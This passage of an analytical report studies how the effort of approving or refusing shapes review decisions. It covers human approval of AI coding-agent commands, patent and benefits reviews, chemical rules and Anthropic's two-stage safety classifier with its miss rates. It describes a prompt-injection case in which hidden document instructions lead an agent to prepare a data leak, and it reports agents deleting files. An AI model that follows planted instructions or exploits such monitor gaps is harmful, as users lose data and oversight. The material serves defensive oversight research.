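The fall from 17 to 5 percent within a session suggests that something besides the fixed effort of refusing contributed. Tired testers may have stopped reading. They may also have formed a habit of pressing the same key, which a short rest wouldn't necessarily break.

The testers could also have reasonably concluded from what they had seen that bad commands were rare. Suppose a tester starts as if she had already seen 20 commands, 1 of them bad. After 50 more, all harmless, her estimate of the share that are bad falls from 5 percent to 1 in 70, or about 1.4 percent. Reading the next prompt now seems much less worthwhile, even if she is wide awake. A break would restore a tired tester's attention but not change this estimate, while a warning that a dangerous command had just appeared would raise it immediately.

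Effort could also contribute to the decline. People who want to finish may value their time more as the session goes on, and so need stronger suspicion before they reject a request, even if rejecting takes the same number of seconds. Testers who saw more than 50 prompts may also have been different from the start, for example because they approved quickly and so got through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

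Whatever caused it, the decline accounts for only a small part of the failures. If testers had kept up their early performance, they would have caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6 percent. Habit could still explain some of the early failures, because testers may have brought it from their ordinary work.

### What developers say about approving without a close look

In a survey in August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often do so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21 percent for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for using the internet or connected services.

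Developers who reviewed code carefully were not reliably more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of changed code were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that these comparisons give people something concrete to check, which fits the idea that readability matters.

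The survey gives mixed support to the idea that people review more carefully when more is at stake. Developers were most careful about passwords, as we would expect if that were true. But the 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving six of the seven types without close review more often than others did. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to be enough to make people review closely. But some may have learned of the problems because they had approved too much, and we can't tell from the survey which came first.

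Half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This is the closest any of these developers came to naming effort as the reason, but the survey statement already included that reason, and it was about finished code, not permission prompts. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions more demanding were somewhat more likely to agree with the statement (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 is a perfect match).

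Wu and colleagues didn't ask how many prompts people faced, and they leave the hypothesis that developers look less closely as requests pile up for later work. They point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so their 64 percent measures habits rather than mistakes. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones.

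### Damaged and leaked files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 described actual harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 pointed out a weakness without showing harm. The researchers labeled the first 100 by hand, then reviewed labels that an AI agent proposed for the rest.

They judged that the user's review, or lack of it, contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. In 80 of those, the actions were approved automatically, typically because the user had turned prompts off. In 31, the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision. A few cases involved both.

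In most of the 105 cases, then, the important choice came before the harmful command, when the user decided not to answer prompts at all. Zhong and colleagues say users accept that risk to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. If so, they are avoiding the total effort of reviewing commands, including harmless ones, rather than the extra work of refusing a bad one. Making refusal easier wouldn't help these users because they never see the prompt.

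In 40 percent of the cases where the reports made the outcome clear, the user couldn't fully recover the files or secrets involved. The damage took substantial work to repair in another 29 percent and was easy to undo in 31 percent. One agent wiped a whole drive because a command had misplaced quotation marks.

These figures can't show how often people approve bad requests. Users are more likely to post about a lost drive than about a bad command they refused, and Zhong and colleagues had no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. They also used the reports to argue for their own filesystem, which lets users review and undo changes later. Even by their count, the user's part in the review contributed to fewer cases than the agent's mistakes (168) or failures in the surrounding software's safeguards (218).

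### An experiment that varies only the effort

Researchers could measure how much the effort of refusing matters by planting dangerous commands, as Anthropic did, and randomly assigning testers to one of two ways to refuse. Half would press one key, and the agent would find another way to continue. The other half would have to type a new instruction before the agent moved on. If the extra effort discourages refusals, the one-key group should catch more dangerous commands from the start of the session. That group should also refuse more harmless commands, because its members would refuse on weaker suspicion, so the researchers would need to count both.

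The researchers could also show half of each group a plain statement of what the command would change. If testers miss dangerous commands mainly because understanding them takes work, those who see the statement should catch more of them without refusing more harmless ones. Placing the dangerous command at a random point, and giving some testers a break before it, would help distinguish tiredness from effort that stays the same for every request. Testers would also need to risk losing something, such as a bonus, if they approve a destructive command.

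Such an experiment wouldn't have to be much larger than Anthropic's. If refusing were easy for half of 1,053 testers and laborious for the other half, researchers would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 13.6 to 20 percent.

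## What happens when approving is made costlier or refusing cheaper?

Legislators, agencies and software companies have all changed how much work it takes to approve or refuse something, though seldom to test a theory. If effort affects decisions, adding work to approvals should make them rarer, and removing work from refusals should make them more common. Both changes should also increase wrongful refusals, because reviewers who need less certainty to refuse will more often refuse things they should have approved. Most of these reforms changed several things at once, and few of the institutions counted wrongful refusals.

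### A second review of every allowed business-method patent

In 1998 a federal appeals court confirmed that inventors could patent methods of doing business. Critics soon complained that the patent office was granting patents on familiar practices carried out by computer. In March 2000 the office began requiring a second review of every business-method application that an examiner wanted to allow, which it had never done in any other field. According to *Administrative Patent Levers* (Orozco, 2012), the second reviewer spent about an hour on each application and flagged problems for the examiner or her supervisor.

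An allowance could now be sent back to the examiner with questions, so it no longer reliably ended her work on the file. A colleague was also more likely to notice a careless allowance. In the threshold formula, the extra work of rejecting shrinks and the examiner's personal loss from a wrongful acceptance grows. Both changes should make her more willing to reject.

Rejections rose quickly. Out-Law, a legal news service citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the patent office rejected 38 percent of business-method applications in 1999, 44 percent in the first three months of 2000 and 64 percent in the last three. The increase to 44 percent came too early to be a result of the second review. Patently-O (2005) published the office's figures for the next four fiscal years.

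| Fiscal year | New applications | Allowed | Abandoned | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 8,700 | 433 | 529 | 45% |
| 2002 | 6,700 | 492 | 1,400 | 26% |
| 2003 | 6,000 | 495 | 2,598 | 16% |
| 2004 | 6,300 | 283 | 2,289 | 11% |

Until 2004, the share of applications allowed fell because applicants abandoned many more of them, while the number allowed rose slightly. Stricter examiners could have caused the increase in abandonments, since applicants often give up after a rejection. But many of the applications came from the internet boom, and some of the companies that filed them had presumably failed or lost interest by the time an examiner got to their applications.

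Orozco explains that the patent office had also begun requiring examiners to search a fixed list of databases, including newspapers and trade publications, for every business-method application. The office added training, revised its guidelines and checked larger samples of finished work. Better searches should lead to more justified rejections, even if examiners are no more reluctant to allow applications.

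The office later relaxed the second review. By May 2005, it had become a meeting at which the examiner explained to two senior colleagues why she wanted to allow the application. The office expected to allow more than 700 applications that year, up from 283, and Patently-O thought the new procedure might be part of the reason. A fall followed by a recovery is harder to blame on a general trend than a fall alone, though 700 was only a projection. According to the law firm Finnegan (2011), the number of business-method examiners also more than quadrupled in ten years, and the allowance rate climbed to 23.5 percent in 2010.

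### Did the second review improve the patents?

By the patent office's own measure, the second review worked. Orozco reports that the office's quality reviewers reopened none of the business-method applications allowed in fiscal year 2001 and only one in 2002. The office later extended the second review to other fields. According to an answer written from the office's point of view in Inventors Digest's *What is the intent of the “Second Pair of Eyes” practice*, the error rate among allowances fell from 5.3 percent in 2004 to 4.6 percent in 2005 and kept falling for three more years.

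These figures leave out rejected applications. An examiner who allows only the most obviously good applications will have a very low error rate among her allowances, however many good ones she rejects.

Outside evidence on the patents themselves is less favorable. *Financial Patent Quality* (Lerner, Speen and colleagues, 2015) compared 2,799 finance patents granted between 2001 and 2010 with patents in other fields. The finance patents cited fewer earlier works from outside the patent system, especially academic research, even though examiners had added more such citations to them than to other patents. Examiners therefore seem to have searched harder, but not enough to make up for what applicants left out. However, a short list of citations doesn't make a patent invalid, and the comparison starts after the second review began, so it can't show whether finance patents had improved. The study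 was sponsored by a company that campaigns on patent quality.

The reform may also have addressed a problem that didn't exist. In *The Business Method Patent Myth*, Allison and Tiller compared internet business-method patents issued through 1999 with patents in general and concluded that critics had no data to support calling them inferior. Orozco notes that the National Academy of Sciences was still concerned that examiners might be missing earlier business practices that nobody had written down. If Allison and Tiller were right, the second review made examiners reject applications that would have passed in any other field.

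There are signs of overcorrection, but none is strong. A commentator on the blog IPBiz (2005) guessed that pressure over errors had made examiners across the office "reluctant to allow anything." IPWatchdog's *Allowance Rates for Art Units Examining Business Methods* (2013) found one unit of examiners that had allowed only 6.3 percent of applications, compared with 59.8 percent across all the business-method units. All the units worked under the same law, so the gap suggests that some applicants were unlucky in which unit they were assigned. Low rates in incomplete data can mislead, since the same database had shown another unit at 5.6 percent a year earlier and at 51.8 percent after more cases were added. But the rate for the unit at 6.3 percent hardly changed after its number of cases tripled.

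Extra work for one category also gives applicants a reason to avoid that category. Orozco cites a Facebook application for matching the terms people use on social media with topics and demographic groups. The office classified it as database technology, so it avoided the stricter review.

The second review took only about 500 hours a year, at one hour for each of roughly 500 allowances. Examining 28 applications would take about as long, at Lemley's figure of 18 hours each. The backlog grew by thousands of applications a year, mainly because so many new ones arrived. Even so, USPTO said in Inventors Digest that such reviews are too resource-intensive to sustain for long. Since fiscal year 2026, it has directed extra reviews toward areas whose outcomes are statistically unusual.

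### Checking the judges who awarded benefits most often

The Social Security Administration had tried something similar with its own judges in the 1980s. The Bellmon Amendment, part of a 1980 law, required the agency to review judges' decisions on its own initiative. From October 1981, the agency singled out judges with high award rates and had its Appeals Council examine their awards before they took effect.

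Judges on the list could now have their awards sent back to them, while their denials still came back only if the claimant appealed. A judge could get off the list by denying more claims, whether or not the claimants deserved benefits.

The agency had some reason to suspect that judges were too generous. For a 1982 report to Congress, it had the same cases decided several times. The judges had awarded benefits in 64 percent of them, while the Appeals Council would have awarded them in 48 percent. Reviewers applying state examiners' stricter standards would have awarded them in only 13 percent. The gap between 48 and 13 percent came largely from the choice of standard, so the study couldn't establish how many of the judges' awards were wrong.

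The judges' association sued, and in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal district court found that the agency's persistent attention to award rates had created an atmosphere of tension and unfairness and could have compromised judges' independence. The agency had already changed the program, so the court did not order it to stop.

Award rates from those years are a poor test of the mechanism because the same 1980 law also led the agency to re-examine people already receiving benefits. The agency cut off hundreds of thousands of them before Congress tightened the rules in 1984, and many won their benefits back on appeal. A judge who became stricter in 1982 could have been reacting to the reviews of his awards or to the agency becoming stricter overall.

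The way the agency chose judges was itself flawed, because a high award rate can come from a generous judge or from a run of strong cases, as the formula for approval rates shows. Choosing decisions at random, or choosing judges whose decisions reviewers often found wrong in either direction, would have made careless awards riskier without rewarding careless denials.

### When silence no longer meant approval

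Before 2016, American law allowed new industrial chemicals almost by default. A manufacturer notified the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which normally had 90 days to respond. If the agency did nothing, the company could begin production. To restrict the chemical, the agency had to find grounds and issue an order, but it could allow the chemical without making any finding. The EPA has said that it made a formal safety determination for only about one in five of the new chemicals submitted to it.

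The Lautenberg Chemical Safety Act of June 2016 requires the EPA to rule on every new chemical before the manufacturer can start producing it. The EPA can find that the chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk, that it does or may pose one, or that there isn't enough information to judge. In the last two cases, it has to impose restrictions. Approving now requires a written conclusion too, and if a reviewer runs out of time, the chemical stays off the market.

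This ended wrongful acceptances that happened because no one got around to a file. The shortage of time then caused delays instead. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency typically completed fewer than 10 percent of its reviews within 90 days between 2017 and 2022. The agency said the delays came from a lack of staff and money for the larger task.

Delay harms the public as well as manufacturers when a new chemical is safer than the one it would replace. Nobody knows how many of the chemicals that once entered the market without a determination were dangerous, or how many of those now waiting are safe. So although the law shows that changing the default shifts the burden of insufficient review time from the public to the applicant, it can't show whether the decisions are better.

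### Templates, reason codes and credit for time

Making refusals easier reduces the same difference in effort without adding work to approvals. A template gives the reviewer standard wording for a rejection, and a reason code lets her choose the ground from a list. A time credit counts the hours she spends on a rejection toward her quota.

The earlier reviewer considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, spends two extra hours on each rejection, and counts an hour as 0.4 of a mistake. She therefore rejects an item only if she is at least 90 percent sure it is bad. A template that halves the extra work lowers that threshold to 70 percent, and crediting her with 1.5 of the two extra hours instead lowers it to 60 percent. Either reform should lead her to reject some items that she already suspects but now approves.

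Making approval harder or rejection easier doesn't help much if the reviewer hasn't found the defect, because she would then accept the item even if rejecting it took no extra work. In the earlier search example, spending one saved hour on searching raises the share of defects she finds from 78 to only 80 percent. If her manager raises her quota to match the time saved, that share doesn't rise at all.

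*Decreasing the Patent Office's Incentives to Grant Invalid Patents* (The Hamilton Project, 2017), which summarizes proposals by Frakes and Wasserman, recommends giving all patent examiners more time, with the largest increases for the senior examiners who now have the least.

The Hamilton Project also recommends letting applicants refile only once, which would reduce the work that follows a rejection. Frakes and Wasserman have some evidence that this work makes approval more likely. Between 1986 and 2010, the office granted patents at higher rates in fields where applicants often refile than in fields where they seldom do. As the threshold formula predicts, this gap tended to widen as the backlog grew. A limit would hurt some honest applicants, such as biotechnology inventors, who often need to refine a claim in stages. When the office tried to limit refiling in 2007, opponents questioned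 whether it had the authority.

Some efficiency measures accidentally widen the gap in work between approving and refusing. Social Security's simpler template, for example, covered only fully favorable decisions. An office that wanted to avoid any push toward awards would have introduced templates for both outcomes.

Making refusal easier can also lead reviewers to reject too readily. If a reviewer can enter a code instead of writing a reason, she can refuse without having one, as the Cigna doctors reportedly did. Requiring her to cite the passage or fact behind the code makes this awkward, and takes little time when she has a real ground. Similarly, if an office credits reviewers with more hours for a rejection than it takes, a busy reviewer gains by rejecting.

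There is little direct evidence on what happens when approving takes more work or refusing takes less. The patent office added time and credit together in 2010, so the effects of the two can't be separated. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type a correction slightly reduced rejections. This suggests that removing a small task would bring back about as many rejections, including some unfounded ones.

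### Standing rules for an AI agent

Setting a rule that an agent may never do something is about the least effortful way to refuse, because the user refuses once and the software blocks every later attempt. Yan tested such rules in the simulated day described earlier. One group answered every prompt, and another had a model approve the safer actions. A third group of 35 people wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

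| Who decided | Unwanted actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 60% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model first, then user | 54% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| User's own rules, then user | 40% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

After adjustment, the group with the rules blocked 20 percentage points less than the group that answered every prompt and 14.5 points less than the group with the model. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

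Participants rarely used the low-effort way to refuse, a "never" rule. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and 16 to "never". Of the 148 unwanted actions that ran, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically because of an "allow" rule.

They had good reason to avoid "never" in three of the categories, which included actions the user's own tasks required. A ban on spending would have blocked the airport ride as well as the lounge pass. None of the user's tasks required reading private information, so a ban on reading it would not have interfered with them, yet 23 of the 35 still chose "ask." They couldn't know in advance that they would never need an exception.

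It is harder to explain why the rules group approved 67 percent of the unwanted actions the assistant asked them about, compared with 40 percent in the group that answered every prompt. People who banned a category never saw its prompts, so those who did see them may have been more permissive to begin with. But that can't explain the whole gap, because 60 percent of all unwanted actions in the rules group ran, even when the total includes those the bans blocked.

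Perhaps writing the rules made people feel protected, or perhaps actions looked more legitimate when they came through people's own rules. Yan's study doesn't establish either explanation. Participants also didn't always follow their stated preferences. In 56 cases, a participant had said beforehand that the assistant should never take an action but then left the action's category on "ask." Participants approved 24 of those actions when the prompt appeared.

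Yan recruited some of the rules group later instead of assigning them at random. Among the participants originally assigned at random, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules.

Yan suggests that the tool could propose narrower rules based on past answers, such as allowing messages to one recipient. For actions that can be undone, he also suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This would reduce interruptions but make approval even easier, since the user could approve by doing nothing.

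### Prompts that show the consequence

Permission prompts usually describe only the next step, which can look harmless even when the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a document mislead the agent into copying the full invoice data into a file, and it then asks to send that file to the auditor. Nothing in the request looks wrong, because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

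The researchers had 80 unpaid volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
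| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe requests were 31 percentage points lower with the fullest prompt than with the shortest, while approvals of safe requests were only 6 points lower. The fullest prompt made people better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, which templates and quicker ways to refuse can't do. If it had only made people more willing to refuse, the two approval rates should have fallen by more similar amounts.

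Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. Stating the consequence may have added to it, but the adjusted result was only about 8 points better than with the full log, and the uncertainty ranged from 20 points better to 4 points worse. It saved about five seconds compared with the log. It didn't help with dangers that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either prompt.

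The better prompts also took twice as long to answer as the short description. The extra time is well worth it when half of all requests are unsafe. If only 1 in 1,000 were unsafe, the fullest prompt would take users about 4.7 more hours per 1,000 requests and stop about 0.3 more unsafe actions, or roughly 15 hours for each one stopped. Users would also refuse about 59 more safe requests. People who met danger that rarely would probably read less carefully than the volunteers did, so stopping each unsafe action could take even longer. So these prompts make the most sense for the few actions that could do serious harm.

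Hossain and colleagues also tested the software that would supply the consequences, this time without people. When it blocked any action it judged forbidden or couldn't assess, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacks, down from 52. The agent completed 100 of 120 harmless tasks, down from 104. Blocking whatever can't be assessed stops more harmless work when evidence is missing more often. With incomplete records of what an agent had done, the software couldn't assess many harmless actions, and completion dropped to 77 percent.

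### A second look at refusals only

Extra work doesn't tire automated reviewers, but their designers still have to decide where to apply it. Anthropic reports that the check behind auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in its tester study, far more than the testers did, and performed equally well regardless of session length. It allowed only 6 of the 143 commands that people refused.

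An earlier version, which Anthropic described in March 2026, worked in two stages. A fast filter checked each action that existing rules hadn't let through, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the filter flagged an action for blocking, a slower stage examined it again and could overrule the refusal. Actions that the filter passed went ahead without further review.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
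|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

A second stage that examines only proposed refusals can turn them into approvals, but it can't catch a bad action that the first stage let through. However good it is, it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. The patent office's second review, by contrast, examined only proposed allowances, so it could catch bad patents but couldn't reverse the refusal of a good application.

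The second stage was still selective, reversing about 95 percent of the wrongful refusals and about 11 percent of the correct ones. If 1 action in 1,000 were dangerous, it would let through one more dangerous action for every 780 or so false alarms it removed. Many users would accept that trade, because constant false alarms might drive them to turn the check off. The trade is worse where a single mistake could destroy something irreplaceable. The 17 percent miss rate on real cases is also based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could easily be half or nearly twice as high.

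Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the check was arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action. It has since strengthened the check. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the share of artificial attacks that got through fell from 12 to 7 percent after the changes. The 89 percent from the tester study isn't directly comparable with the earlier figures, because the study's commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real cases were often ambiguous. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the newer version blocked in that study, so readers can't tell whether the higher catch rate came with more false alarms.

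Among the flagged real sessions described earlier, 2.4 percent of those in auto mode and 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious unrequested harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

To find out what a check misses, a designer could also send a random sample of its approvals through the slower stage. A small sample would add little work and would reveal wrongful acceptances that otherwise are discovered only after they cause damage. Prendergast's model implies that officials should face similar spot checks.
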